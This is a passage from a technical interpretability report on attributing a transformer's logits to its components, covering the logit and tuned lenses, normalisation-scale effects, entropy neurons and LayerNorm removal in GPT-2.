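Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the final centred logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. As a check, the researchers cut each group's direct path to the logits, and the loss rose by between 11% and 714% across all four groups and all eight relations in their results. The logit percentages need more caution because they leave out several components that lower the right answer's logit.

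### Two applications from 2026

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) trains an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell. The trained model filled in 98.4% of cells correctly on puzzles it had not seen.

Kniazev and Fijalkow first computed the contributions of heads in the middle layers. Many of these heads attend to particular rows, columns or boxes, lowering the logits of digits already present there and raising those of missing digits. To check this, they replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages. The logits of illegal moves rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the region each head covers and fell slightly in similar regions elsewhere.

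They then split the final MLP layer and found 91 neurons, one or two per cell, that detect when their cell has only one possible digit left. Projecting each neuron's output column onto the logits gave an average increase of 3.00 for all nine digits in its own cell and almost none for other cells. But replacing a cell's neurons with their average activation lowered the correct move's logit by 11.4.

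The 3.00 and the 11.4 probably measure different things. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe the 3.00 as the boost from a firing neuron, but they calculated it from the output column, without multiplying by the activation. They had also selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3.0 higher when their cell had one candidate left. Multiplying 3.00 by that difference gives about 9 or more, which is much closer to 11.4. No later layer can respond to a change in the final MLP, so here an ablation and a direct attribution should nearly agree.

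Whether these neurons appear important depends on the target. They mainly determine which cell the model fills next. They raise the logits of all nine digits in a cell equally, so they contribute almost nothing to the logit difference between two digits in the same cell. The correct digit already ranked first within its cell before the final MLP in 98.77% of cases.

In the second application, a large contribution turned out to be uninformative. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, as rank 0 or rank 1. The last MLP layer's average absolute contribution was 7.5 times that of an individual attention head and 3.2 times that of the first MLP layer.

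Konda then ranked the 512 neurons in the last MLP layer of one representative model by how strongly their output weights affect the difference between the two class logits. The combined contributions of the top five separated the classes with a score of about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Adding the sixth neuron raised the score to about 0.88. A neuron with a large output weight can still contribute about the same amount to every curve, which doesn't help separate the classes.

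In the same model, a small contribution can also be informative. Konda identified 20 neurons whose activations best separate the classes. Together they add an average of 9.71 to rank 0's lead on rank-0 curves, but only 1.19 on rank-1 curves. The model recognises rank-1 curves mainly by the absence of a contribution towards rank 0, so you might overlook these neurons if you looked only at rank-1 curves.

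### Counting the components behind a prediction

After dividing a logit among thousands of neurons, you can estimate how many it depends on by ranking them by contribution and counting how many you need to reach 90% of the total. Because contributions can be positive or negative, "the total" could mean the net sum, the sum of the positive contributions, or the sum of the absolute values.

Suppose four components contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 logits, another 3,000 contribute 0.01 each, and another 3,000 contribute −0.01 each. The small contributions cancel exactly, but they have a huge effect on two of the counts:

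| Total used | Value | 90% of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Positive only | 40 | 36 | 2,604 |
| Absolute | 70 | 63 | 5,304 |

Oskin's September 2026 preprint reports this kind of cancellation in 18 real models. He trained six of them, and the other twelve are public models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Across the 18, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net. At that ratio, the positive contributions total eight times the net, and the absolute values of all contributions total fifteen times the net.

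He counts neurons and *attention channels*. A head in GPT-2 small calculates 64 numbers, and a channel is one of these numbers multiplied by its own column of the output matrix. A model of this design has 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels, for a total of 46,080 components. Neither the count nor the net includes the embeddings.

For his main model, which uses the GPT-2 small design, the median prediction needed 53 components to reach 90% of the net, 11,974 to reach 90% of the positive total, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the absolute total. All three counts use the same predictions and contributions. Across the models, the absolute count ranged from about 3,000 to 200,000, while the net count was usually in the dozens. In a separate test on 100 pairs of predictions per model, however, the median net count was 146 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 250 for Gemma-3 1B.

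Oskin prefers the net because the opposing contributions are spread thinly over tens of thousands of components and almost cancel. He attributes them to general upkeep of the residual stream, not to a competing answer. This is reasonable when the opposition is spread out. But if three components contribute 5, 5 and −8, the net is 2 and a single component exceeds 90% of it, yet removing the other positive component would make the total negative. The net count is therefore more informative alongside a list of the largest opposing components, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

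He used ablations to check whether the components with the largest contributions matter. On his main model, removing a median of 13 of them at the predicting position changed the prediction, while removing the same number of random components rarely did. The target logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions, because the remaining components responded to the change.

He also searched for small sets of neurons and channels that could produce the prediction when all others at that position were set to zero. The median set had eight components. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction in 115 cases, and the eight with the largest contributions did so in only 7%. The search was given the prediction it had to reproduce, and the full model processed the rest of the text, so the result doesn't mean that eight components can replace the model.

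A small net count does not make the rest of the model unimportant. In another of his tests, he kept only the components that supply 90% of the net and removed everything else at that position. The predicted token's lead over its closest rival fell by 10.84 logits, which is still a large loss, compared with 36.18 when he kept a random set of the same size. Components outside the net count supply inputs to the ones inside it, and a direct contribution does not include this effect.

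The count also depends on the size of the unit and on the prediction. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces the median from 53 to 24 and raises attention's share of the components from 27% to 45%. Confident predictions need fewer components, and Oskin used only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3.

Channels are also a less natural unit than heads or neurons. You can mix a head's 64 numbers together and undo the mixing in its output matrix without changing what the head adds to the residual stream, but each channel's contribution will change. A neuron's nonlinearity prevents this kind of mixing. Two models with identical heads and identical predictions could therefore have different channel counts.

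## Reading the prediction layer by layer

A component's contribution to the final logit doesn't tell you what the model would have predicted at an earlier depth. For that, you can cut the layer sum short. The stream after layer $\ell$, written $x_\ell$, is a partial sum, the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written. Passing it through the final normalisation and the unembedding, as if the remaining layers did not exist, gives a logit for every token:

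$$z_t^{(\ell)} = u_t \cdot \text{Norm}(x_\ell)$$

Reading a model's prediction after each layer is called the *logit lens*. In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2, using a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then better predictions, which the last layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor" and the final one was "oregressive". Later predictions are not always more accurate. After "model with 175", the early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, but the abstract continues with "billion".

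This method isn't mathematically guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer, and the unembedding would then turn the intermediate states into gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. A residual layer can easily leave the stream unchanged, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

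### Why a step between readings may not be a contribution

It is tempting to subtract each reading from the next and call the difference that layer's contribution. This works only if both readings use the same scale, and the logit lens normally divides each partial sum by its own. In the example with four vectors, where the target is A's logit minus B's, the two choices give these readings:

| Stream after | Dot product with $(1, -1, 0, 1)$ | Own scale | Reading with own scale | Reading with final scale |
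|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.4 |
| Attention 1 | 8 | 3.32 | 2.41 | 1.6 |
| MLP 1 | 5 | 3.24 | 1.54 | 1.0 |
| Attention 2 | 6 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 1.2 |

With the final scale, the steps are 1.2, −0.6 and 0.2, which are exactly the contributions of the three layers. With each state's own scale, the last step is −0.34, so attention 2 seems to weaken A's lead even though it wrote in A's favour. To see why, write $v$ for $u_A - u_B$, $c_\ell$ for the layer's output and $s_\ell$ for the scale of the partial sum $x_\ell$. The step is then

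$$\frac{v \cdot x_\ell}{s_\ell} - \frac{v \cdot x_{\ell-1}}{s_{\ell-1}} = \frac{v \cdot c_\ell}{s_\ell} + v \cdot x_{\ell-1} \left( \frac{1}{s_\ell} - \frac{1}{s_{\ell-1}} \right)$$

For attention 2, the first term is 0.20 and the second is −0.54. The second term appears because attention 2 made the whole vector longer, so the normalisation shrank the lead that earlier layers had built.

Both readings are valid, but only the final-scale reading divides the final logit among the layers, because it is a running total of their contributions. The own-scale reading is what the model would output if you deleted every later layer.

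The gap can be large in real models. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) notes that the stream generally grows with depth, so states from different layers don't share a scale. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine 12-layer models with the GPT-2 small design, five of which were usable. In those five, the stream became 1.74 times as long between layer 8 and layer 11, the last layer when counting from zero. Over that span, a lead already in the stream would shrink to about 57% of its value in own-scale readings, even if no layer wrote against it.

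The choice of scale doesn't affect which token ranks first at a given depth, at least in a model without biases, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. But it does affect the probabilities. In the example, A is 4.7 times as probable as B after MLP 1 in the own-scale reading, and 2.7 times as probable in the final-scale reading. So the layer at which "Paris" first becomes the top token doesn't depend on the scale, but its probability at that layer does.

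### Why early readings can look meaningless

The outputs of early layers serve mainly as input to later layers, and training doesn't require the unembedding to turn them into plausible words. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, two parallel sentences each contained the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. The model had kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, but in a form that the logit lens didn't show at the position where the model made the prediction.

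Oskin's five models settled on their predictions late too. On average, the token a model finally predicted became the logit lens's top choice, and stayed there, at layer 9.2. At 39% of positions, this happened only at the last layer. Oskin also passed each attention and MLP output through the final normalisation and the unembedding, and measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. For attention outputs, the angle was 75° to 96° at every depth. For MLP outputs, it stayed near 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° at the end.

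An angle of 90° between a layer's logits and the final logits means only that the two are unrelated. The layer's logits can still be large and favour other tokens, so an early reading can assign a high probability to an irrelevant word. Oskin goes too far in taking an angle near 90° to mean that the unembedding discards the layer's output. His unembedding has 50,257 rows for a stream of width 768, so generally no direction leaves every logit unchanged.

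He attributes the angles to attention averaging vectors from different positions. If those vectors already held next-token predictions, averaging would blend the predictions for different positions. To test this, he rotated the heads' value vectors by 10° towards the directions that the unembedding reads. This increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When he removed the averaging, so that each position kept its own rotated vector, the two rotations increased the loss by almost the same amount. The experiment supports his account of attention but doesn't explain the MLP layers, which don't mix positions. He suggests that they write in similar directions because the information they work on already lies in those directions.

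In his September preprint, Oskin measured how much of an early write's direction remains at the output. He added a small vector $w$ to the stream at 10% of positions in one 12-layer model, then took the cosine between $w$ and the resulting change in the final stream. The cosine is 1 if the change points exactly along $w$ and 0 if it is perpendicular to $w$.

- For vectors added before layer 2, the cosine was 0.11.
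- For vectors added before layer 11, it was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction.

The layer sum still contains the early vector in full, but later layers add their responses to it. If these responses are at right angles to $w$, a cosine of 0.11 means that their sum is about nine times as long as $w$, and a cosine of 0.81 means that it is about 0.7 times as long. Later layers can also write the negative of $w$, which the cosine can't separate from their other responses. Early writes also spread to other positions. For writes at layer 0, the typical change at positions where Oskin had added nothing was 40% as large as at the altered positions, compared with 4% for writes at layer 11.

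The logit lens leaves out all of these responses, just as direct contributions do, because it treats the partial sum as finished.

### The tuned lens

On some models, the logit lens is misleading well beyond the first layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on their example text. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

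The logit lens can be biased, meaning that it gives some tokens too much or too little probability on average over many texts. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distributions from the lens and from the final layer differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although the larger model has 75 times as many parameters.

They trace these failures to two causes. The logit lens replaces everything the later layers would add with zero, but the average of those additions may be far from zero. The directions that carry information also drift between layers. The *tuned lens* corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

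$$z_t^{(\ell)} = u_t \cdot \text{Norm}(A_\ell\, x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Training the full set of $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

Tuned-lens readings were much less biased than logit-lens readings and predicted the next token better throughout the models tested. The choice of lens can also change conclusions about depth. For Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which an answer stops changing with how late in training the model learned that answer. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, but negatively correlated on two of them with the logit lens.

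A learned map might pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers found the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most affected the tuned lens's output, then removed each one from the residual stream and ran the rest of the model. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. This is good evidence that the readings are more than a by-product of training the lens, though an average over many texts doesn't show that any particular reading is reliable.

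The cost is that a step between tuned-lens readings no longer measures what a layer wrote. Even if you hold the scale fixed, the vector that you decode changes between layers by

$$A_\ell\, c_\ell + (A_\ell - A_{\ell-1})\, x_{\ell-1} + b_\ell - b_{\ell-1}$$

Only the first term involves the layer's output, which $A_\ell$ has transformed. The other terms come from switching from one learned map to the next.

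Suppose that attention 2 in the four-vector example wrote the same vector, $(3, 2, 1, 0)$, on every prompt. The tuned lens after MLP 1 could learn that vector as its $b_\ell$ and change nothing else. Its reading would then be 1.2, the model's final answer, before attention 2 had written anything. The step from that reading to the one after attention 2 would be zero, although attention 2 contributes 0.2. In general, if a layer's write can be predicted from an earlier depth, a tuned lens includes it in the reading at that depth.

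The documentation for Tuned Lens, the accompanying software package, describes the reading as the best prediction possible from an intermediate state. More precisely, training optimizes for the best prediction that a linear map plus a constant can extract. A more flexible decoder, such as the model's later layers, might extract more.

### Lenses from 2026

Oskin's September preprint replaces the learned map with measured averages. He placed each candidate token at a fixed position in several texts and averaged the vectors entering each MLP layer at that position. This gives each layer its own table of token vectors, which can replace the unembedding when decoding vectors inside the network.

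He tested the table by trying to identify the eight tokens, out of 512, that most strongly activate a given neuron. Comparing the neuron's input weights with the unembedding recovered about 7% of them, against 1.6% for random guessing. Using the layer's own table instead recovered about 59%, but when the list grew to 256 tokens, the table did worse than chance. The table shows which input tokens a neuron responds to, whereas the logit lens shows which token the model is about to predict.

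In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures each activation's causal effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. That effect can pass through later layers, whereas the logit lens covers only the direct path to the unembedding. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), locates the resulting representations in a band of intermediate layers, where the logit lens is often least informative.

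The lens is relevant to dividing a logit among layers because a middle layer's output can influence the model's words through later layers while contributing almost nothing to the logit directly. The lens's readings are average effects, so you can't add them up to get a logit. The larger claim, that these representations work like the "global workspace" of some theories of consciousness, doesn't affect the division.

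### Choosing between a lens and contributions

In the August preprint, Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer's logit-lens reading towards the final logits. Six of these models were usable and performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Halfway through the network, the logit-lens reading was only about 13° from the final logits, which suggests that the prediction formed early and changed little afterwards.

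In the penalized model, the MLP layers added 9,103 to the answer's logit, in the paper's units, and the attention layers subtracted 8,113. In ordinary models, the MLP layers added 255 and attention added almost nothing. The penalty made the partial sums look like the answer at every depth, but the layers produced those sums by adding very large vectors that mostly cancelled. Lens readings taken after each attention-MLP pair can't reveal this, because each reading shows only what remains after the cancellation.

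A lens is suited to questions about the state at a given depth, such as which tokens rank highest there or at which layer the final answer becomes the top prediction. The logit lens is the natural first choice because it needs no training. If its early readings are implausible, or if the conclusion depends on the exact layer, it is worth checking them against a tuned lens and reporting which lens was used.

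Contributions are suited to questions about what a layer added. In a graph of the partial sums, computed without any learned map and all divided by the final scale, the height of the curve is the running total and each step is one layer's contribution.

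## What the final normalisation does to the contributions

Direct logit attribution divides every component's output by the final scale $s$, as if $s$ were a constant. This division is the only nonlinear step between the layer sum and the logits. Unlike the mean subtraction, gain and bias, it doesn't fold into the unembedding, because every component helps to set the scale. For RMSNorm with width $d$, taking a component $c$ out of the final stream $x$ changes the scale from $s$ to $s_{-c}$, where

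$$s_{-c}^2 = \frac{\lVert x - c \rVert^2}{d} = s^2 - \frac{2\,x \cdot c - \lVert c \rVert^2}{d}$$

This formula ignores the small constant that implementations add. The formula is the same for LayerNorm once you have subtracted the mean from both vectors. When the scale falls, everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

### Removing one component at a time

A component's *direct effect* is the change in the target when you remove its output from the final sum only and recompute the normalisation. With $v$ for the direction $u_A - u_B$, it is

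$$\frac{v \cdot x}{s} - \frac{v \cdot (x - c)}{s_{-c}} = \frac{v \cdot c}{s} + v \cdot (x - c)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s_{-c}}\right)$$

The first term on the right is the contribution. The second comes from rescaling all the other components. In the four-vector example, where A leads B by 1.2 and the scale is 5, removing each component in turn gives:

| Removed | Remaining stream | New scale | A's new lead | Direct effect | Contribution |
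|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(6, 4, 2, 2)$ | 3.87 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Attention 1 | $(4, 4, 4, 0)$ | 3.46 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| MLP 1 | $(9, 2, 3, 2)$ | 4.95 | 1.82 | −0.62 | −0.6 |
| Attention 2 | $(5, 2, 3, 2)$ | 3.24 | 1.54 | −0.34 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 0.41 | 1.2 |

Attention 2's direct effect is −0.34, the same as the last step of the own-scale logit lens, because both compare the stream with and without the last layer. Removing attention 2 takes away the 0.2 it added to A's lead, but the final normalisation then divides by a smaller scale, which raises the remaining lead from 1.0 to 1.54.

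The two measures agree exactly for attention 1, even though removing it changes the scale a lot. The remaining stream gives A and B equal logits, and rescaling a difference of zero leaves it at zero.

The direct effects add up to 0.41, which isn't the total of anything in particular. For a component that is small compared with the stream, the direct effect is approximately

$$\frac{v \cdot c}{s} - \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \frac{v \cdot x}{s}$$

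The fraction $x \cdot c / \lVert x \rVert^2$ is the component's share of the stream's squared length. These shares add up to one, so the approximate effects always add up to zero. In the example, the effects are 0.11, 0.77, −0.65 and −0.23.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that the gradient of the loss has no component along the residual stream, because multiplying the whole stream by a positive number doesn't change its normalised version.

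The formula also shows why the gap between the two measures depends on the target. If a head supplies 0.5% of the stream's squared length, the correction is 0.07 for a "Paris" logit of 14, but only 0.01 for a lead of 2 for "Paris" over "Rome". Many heads contribute no more than a few hundredths of a logit, so when the target is a single logit, the correction can be as large as the contribution.

### Which measure to report

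Contributions are the right measure of how much of A's lead each layer wrote. Unlike direct effects, they add up to the lead, so any chart or percentage breakdown needs them. The direct effect is the right measure of how the lead would change without a component's output in the final sum. In the example, attention 2 wrote 0.2 of A's lead, but removing its output from the final sum would not shrink the lead. The direct effect is also the better baseline for an ablation in which later layers' outputs can change, because both recompute the scale, so the difference between them comes from the later layers.

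You can calculate both from the saved vectors without running the model again, so it makes sense to do this for any component that matters to your conclusion and to report any difference in sign.

Recomputing the scale can also change rankings. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the final scale varies between generation steps but doesn't affect how heads rank within a step. This holds for a frozen scale, which divides every head by the same number, but not for a scale recomputed for each head. In the example, attention 2 has the smallest contribution in absolute size, but its direct effect is twice the embedding's.

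Papers use "direct effect" both for the measure that holds the normalisation scale fixed and for the one that recomputes it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) fixes the RMSNorm divisor at its value from the forward pass, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also holds the scale fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the scale, and this report follows that usage.

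### How far apart the two measures are in GPT-2 small

Baroni and colleagues treat direct logit attribution as an approximation to the direct effect. They calculated both for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The text came from a filtered version of the Pile, a large public text collection, and the target was the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute difference between the two measures by the average absolute direct effect:

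| Model | Average discrepancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The 49% discrepancy is the average error divided by the average effect size, so it doesn't mean that each head's contribution is off by about half. Baroni and colleagues divided the averages because they saw no consistent proportion between the error and the size of the effect. In the four-vector example, the same calculation gives 34%, although the two measures agree almost perfectly for attention 1 and MLP 1, and most of the difference comes from attention 2. The intervals for the first two models overlap so much that ordinary fine-tuning may not have increased the discrepancy.

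Using a logit difference as the target would leave out changes that all tokens share and could give a quite different percentage. The experiment also covers only attention heads, so the figure for MLP layers could be higher or lower.

In an earlier, more reassuring comparison, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) projected the outputs of individual neurons in one MLP layer onto the logits, then measured their effects again by patching only their direct paths to the output. The two sets of results differed mainly in magnitude and led to the same conclusions. This agreement is compatible with a large average discrepancy on the correct token's logit, because a single neuron usually changes the length of the residual stream very little and the study looked at which tokens each neuron favours.

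### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

To get a model with no discrepancy, Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, the average standard deviation at the moment of replacement. What remains is linear apart from a constant term. Replacing all the LayerNorms at once broke the model beyond repair, so they did it gradually while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages:

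1. They fine-tuned the model normally for a few steps.
2. They replaced the normalisation before each MLP layer, from the first layer to the last, with a few training steps between replacements.
3. They did the same for the inputs to the attention heads' queries and keys, then for the inputs to the values.
4. They replaced the final normalisation and continued training.

An extra loss term encouraged the final stream to have a similar standard deviation at every token position. An early version without this term worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models. GPT-2 small took 300 training steps and about an hour and a half of GPU time, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 800 steps and 26 hours.

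The cost in loss was small. These are the average losses on the filtered Pile, where lower is better:

| GPT-2 model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Some of the increase comes from fine-tuning on different text. For GPT-2 Large, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 0.073 of the 0.081 increase. Training for longer didn't close the gap between the models with and without LayerNorm.

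On the unfiltered Pile, however, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three sequences out of about 10,000 caused the high average. Each contained a character or combination of characters that was missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab straight after a line break. The losses grew from that point in the sequence, reaching 5 million on some tokens.

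A loss of 5 million means some wrong token's logit was about 5 million higher than the right token's. The final normalisation makes this practically impossible in an ordinary model. Its output before the gain has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, so apart from constant terms, no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the token's folded unembedding row. A constant divisor sets no such limit. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. This is fair for the average loss on familiar text, but these three sequences suggest that LayerNorm does protect the model on unfamiliar text.

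The 0% discrepancy was guaranteed, because with a constant divisor, subtracting a component from the final stream changes the logits by exactly that component's contribution. The result confirms that the calculation works, but it isn't evidence that contributions are wrong in the original GPT-2, where they still add up to the logit. Contributions can still differ from total effects in the new model, since removing an earlier layer can change the outputs of later ones.

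You could study a version of the model without LayerNorm, but Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in applying the findings to the original because the internals are similar but not identical. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the first token's vector normally becomes almost ten times as long as the others, but without LayerNorm it stays about the same length. Any contribution you measure in the version without LayerNorm therefore needs checking in the original.

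### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons strongly affect the model's output but contribute almost nothing to any logit. Suppose our example model had one more neuron, which writes $(8, 0, 0, -8)$. Its dot product with each of the three unembedding rows is zero, so its contribution to every logit is zero. But the final stream becomes $(16, 4, 4, -6)$ and the scale rises from 5 to 9, which shrinks all three logits to five ninths of their previous values. A's lead over B falls from 1.2 to 0.67, so A goes from 3.3 times as probable as B to 1.9 times. The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities become more even.

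Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons of this kind in the last MLP layer of several models. They call them *entropy neurons* because they change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but the weights point in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among its 768, which is surprising because its unembedding has over 50,000 rows.

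To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, first with the normalisation recomputed and then with the scale frozen. They used 25,600 tokens of web text and tested six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from GPT-2 small. For the random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

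Entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge against confident errors. The strongest one in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very high losses when it is confidently wrong. It becomes more active when a passage repeats, and preventing that increase lowered the entropy by up to 70% on artificially repeated text and up to 20% on natural repetition. Switching off an induction head made the neuron much less active. An induction head can therefore raise the logit of the token it copies and also help activate a neuron that shrinks all the logits, but its contribution includes only the first effect.

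Baroni and colleagues call these confidence neurons, and found the same top three in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. In the original model, replacing the three neurons' activations with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker after ordinary fine-tuning and absent without LayerNorm. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the neurons kept their large weights and lost only the LayerNorm scaling through which they acted.

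The result for GPT-2 XL is unclear. Baroni and colleagues present it as an exception because replacing the top three neurons made the model more confident, but the lower entropy in GPT-2 Medium also means higher confidence.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons is only part of the reason. In GPT-2 small, disabling them in the ordinarily fine-tuned model brought its entropy down to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

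### Evidence from models with RMSNorm

Models with RMSNorm have the same divisor problem. Stolfo and colleagues found that the normalisation scale accounts for around 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. LLaMA2 and Gemma both use RMSNorm, so the kind of normalisation doesn't explain the difference. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, may be a factor. A Pythia model trained with dropout had more directions that its unembedding maps to nearly zero than the same model trained without it.

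*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified entropy neurons from their weights in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found nearly the same ones before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. These neurons may do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that they suppress copying from the context in a range of models, and that disabling them significantly changes the generated text. If you looked only at contributions, you could therefore miss part of what determines whether a model relies on the prompt or on what it learned in training.

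There is also evidence for freezing the scale. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use gradients to estimate how much each input token matters to a model's answer. They hold every normalisation's divisor fixed, because otherwise the gradient includes the boost that the remaining components get when one of them shrinks. They tested the method with and without the freeze on five Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models, all of which use RMSNorm.

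The scores usually got worse when the divisors weren't frozen. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one measure of whether the method had found the important tokens fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was the exception. Without the freeze, it did as well or better on that measure in all six datasets, but worse on a second measure in five of them. The experiment froze the divisors throughout the network, so it doesn't show how much the final one matters.

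Baroni and colleagues found no such benefit when they removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small altogether. Gradient estimates of the effect of swapping activations between two prompts were no more accurate than before. They used the indirect-object task and a different measure of success, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the divisor isn't the only reason gradient estimates are inaccurate.

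Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models of 1 to 30 million parameters to write children's stories, and removed RMSNorm during training. Removing it everywhere except before the unembedding raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. When they also removed the final normalisation, the logits grew rapidly. Once the right token has the highest logit, scaling up every logit by the same factor lowers the loss, and nothing limited this growth. A penalty on changes in the residual stream's scale largely fixed the problem, and the loss was then 0.8% to 1.8% above that of the standard models. Contributions and direct effects are equal only in the models without a final normalisation.

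## Adapting the sum to other architectures

The formulas so far assume a pre-norm model in which every layer adds its output to a single stream, and nothing changes that output before the final normalisation. Many released models depart from this. In all the designs below, though, the vector $x$ that enters the final normalisation is still a sum over components once you freeze the right quantities:

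$$x = \sum_c M_c\, c$$

Here $M_c$ is the linear map that the model applies to component $c$'s output before the final normalisation. The component's contribution is $\hat{u} \cdot M_c\, c$, where $\hat{u}$ again combines the final normalisation and the unembedding. In a plain pre-norm model, $M_c$ is the identity. Constant terms from biases need the same treatment.

### Parallel blocks and mixtures of experts

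In the GPT-NeoX family, which includes Pythia, attention and MLP layers run side by side on the same input:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}_1(x_{\ell-1})) + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}_2(x_{\ell-1}))$$

The sum has the same terms as before, and $M_c$ still changes nothing. However, an MLP layer doesn't receive the output of the attention layer beside it, only the outputs of earlier ones. Oskin left this family out of his study because his readings assume that each MLP layer receives the output of the attention layer just before it. This assumption matters for tracing a neuron's input, but not for dividing the final logit.

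A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have shared experts, which run for every token, and routed experts, which a gate selects. If $S$ is the set of shared experts and $T$ the set of selected ones, the layer's output is

$$m = \sum_{e \in S} E_e(n) + \sum_{e \in T} g_e\, E_e(n)$$

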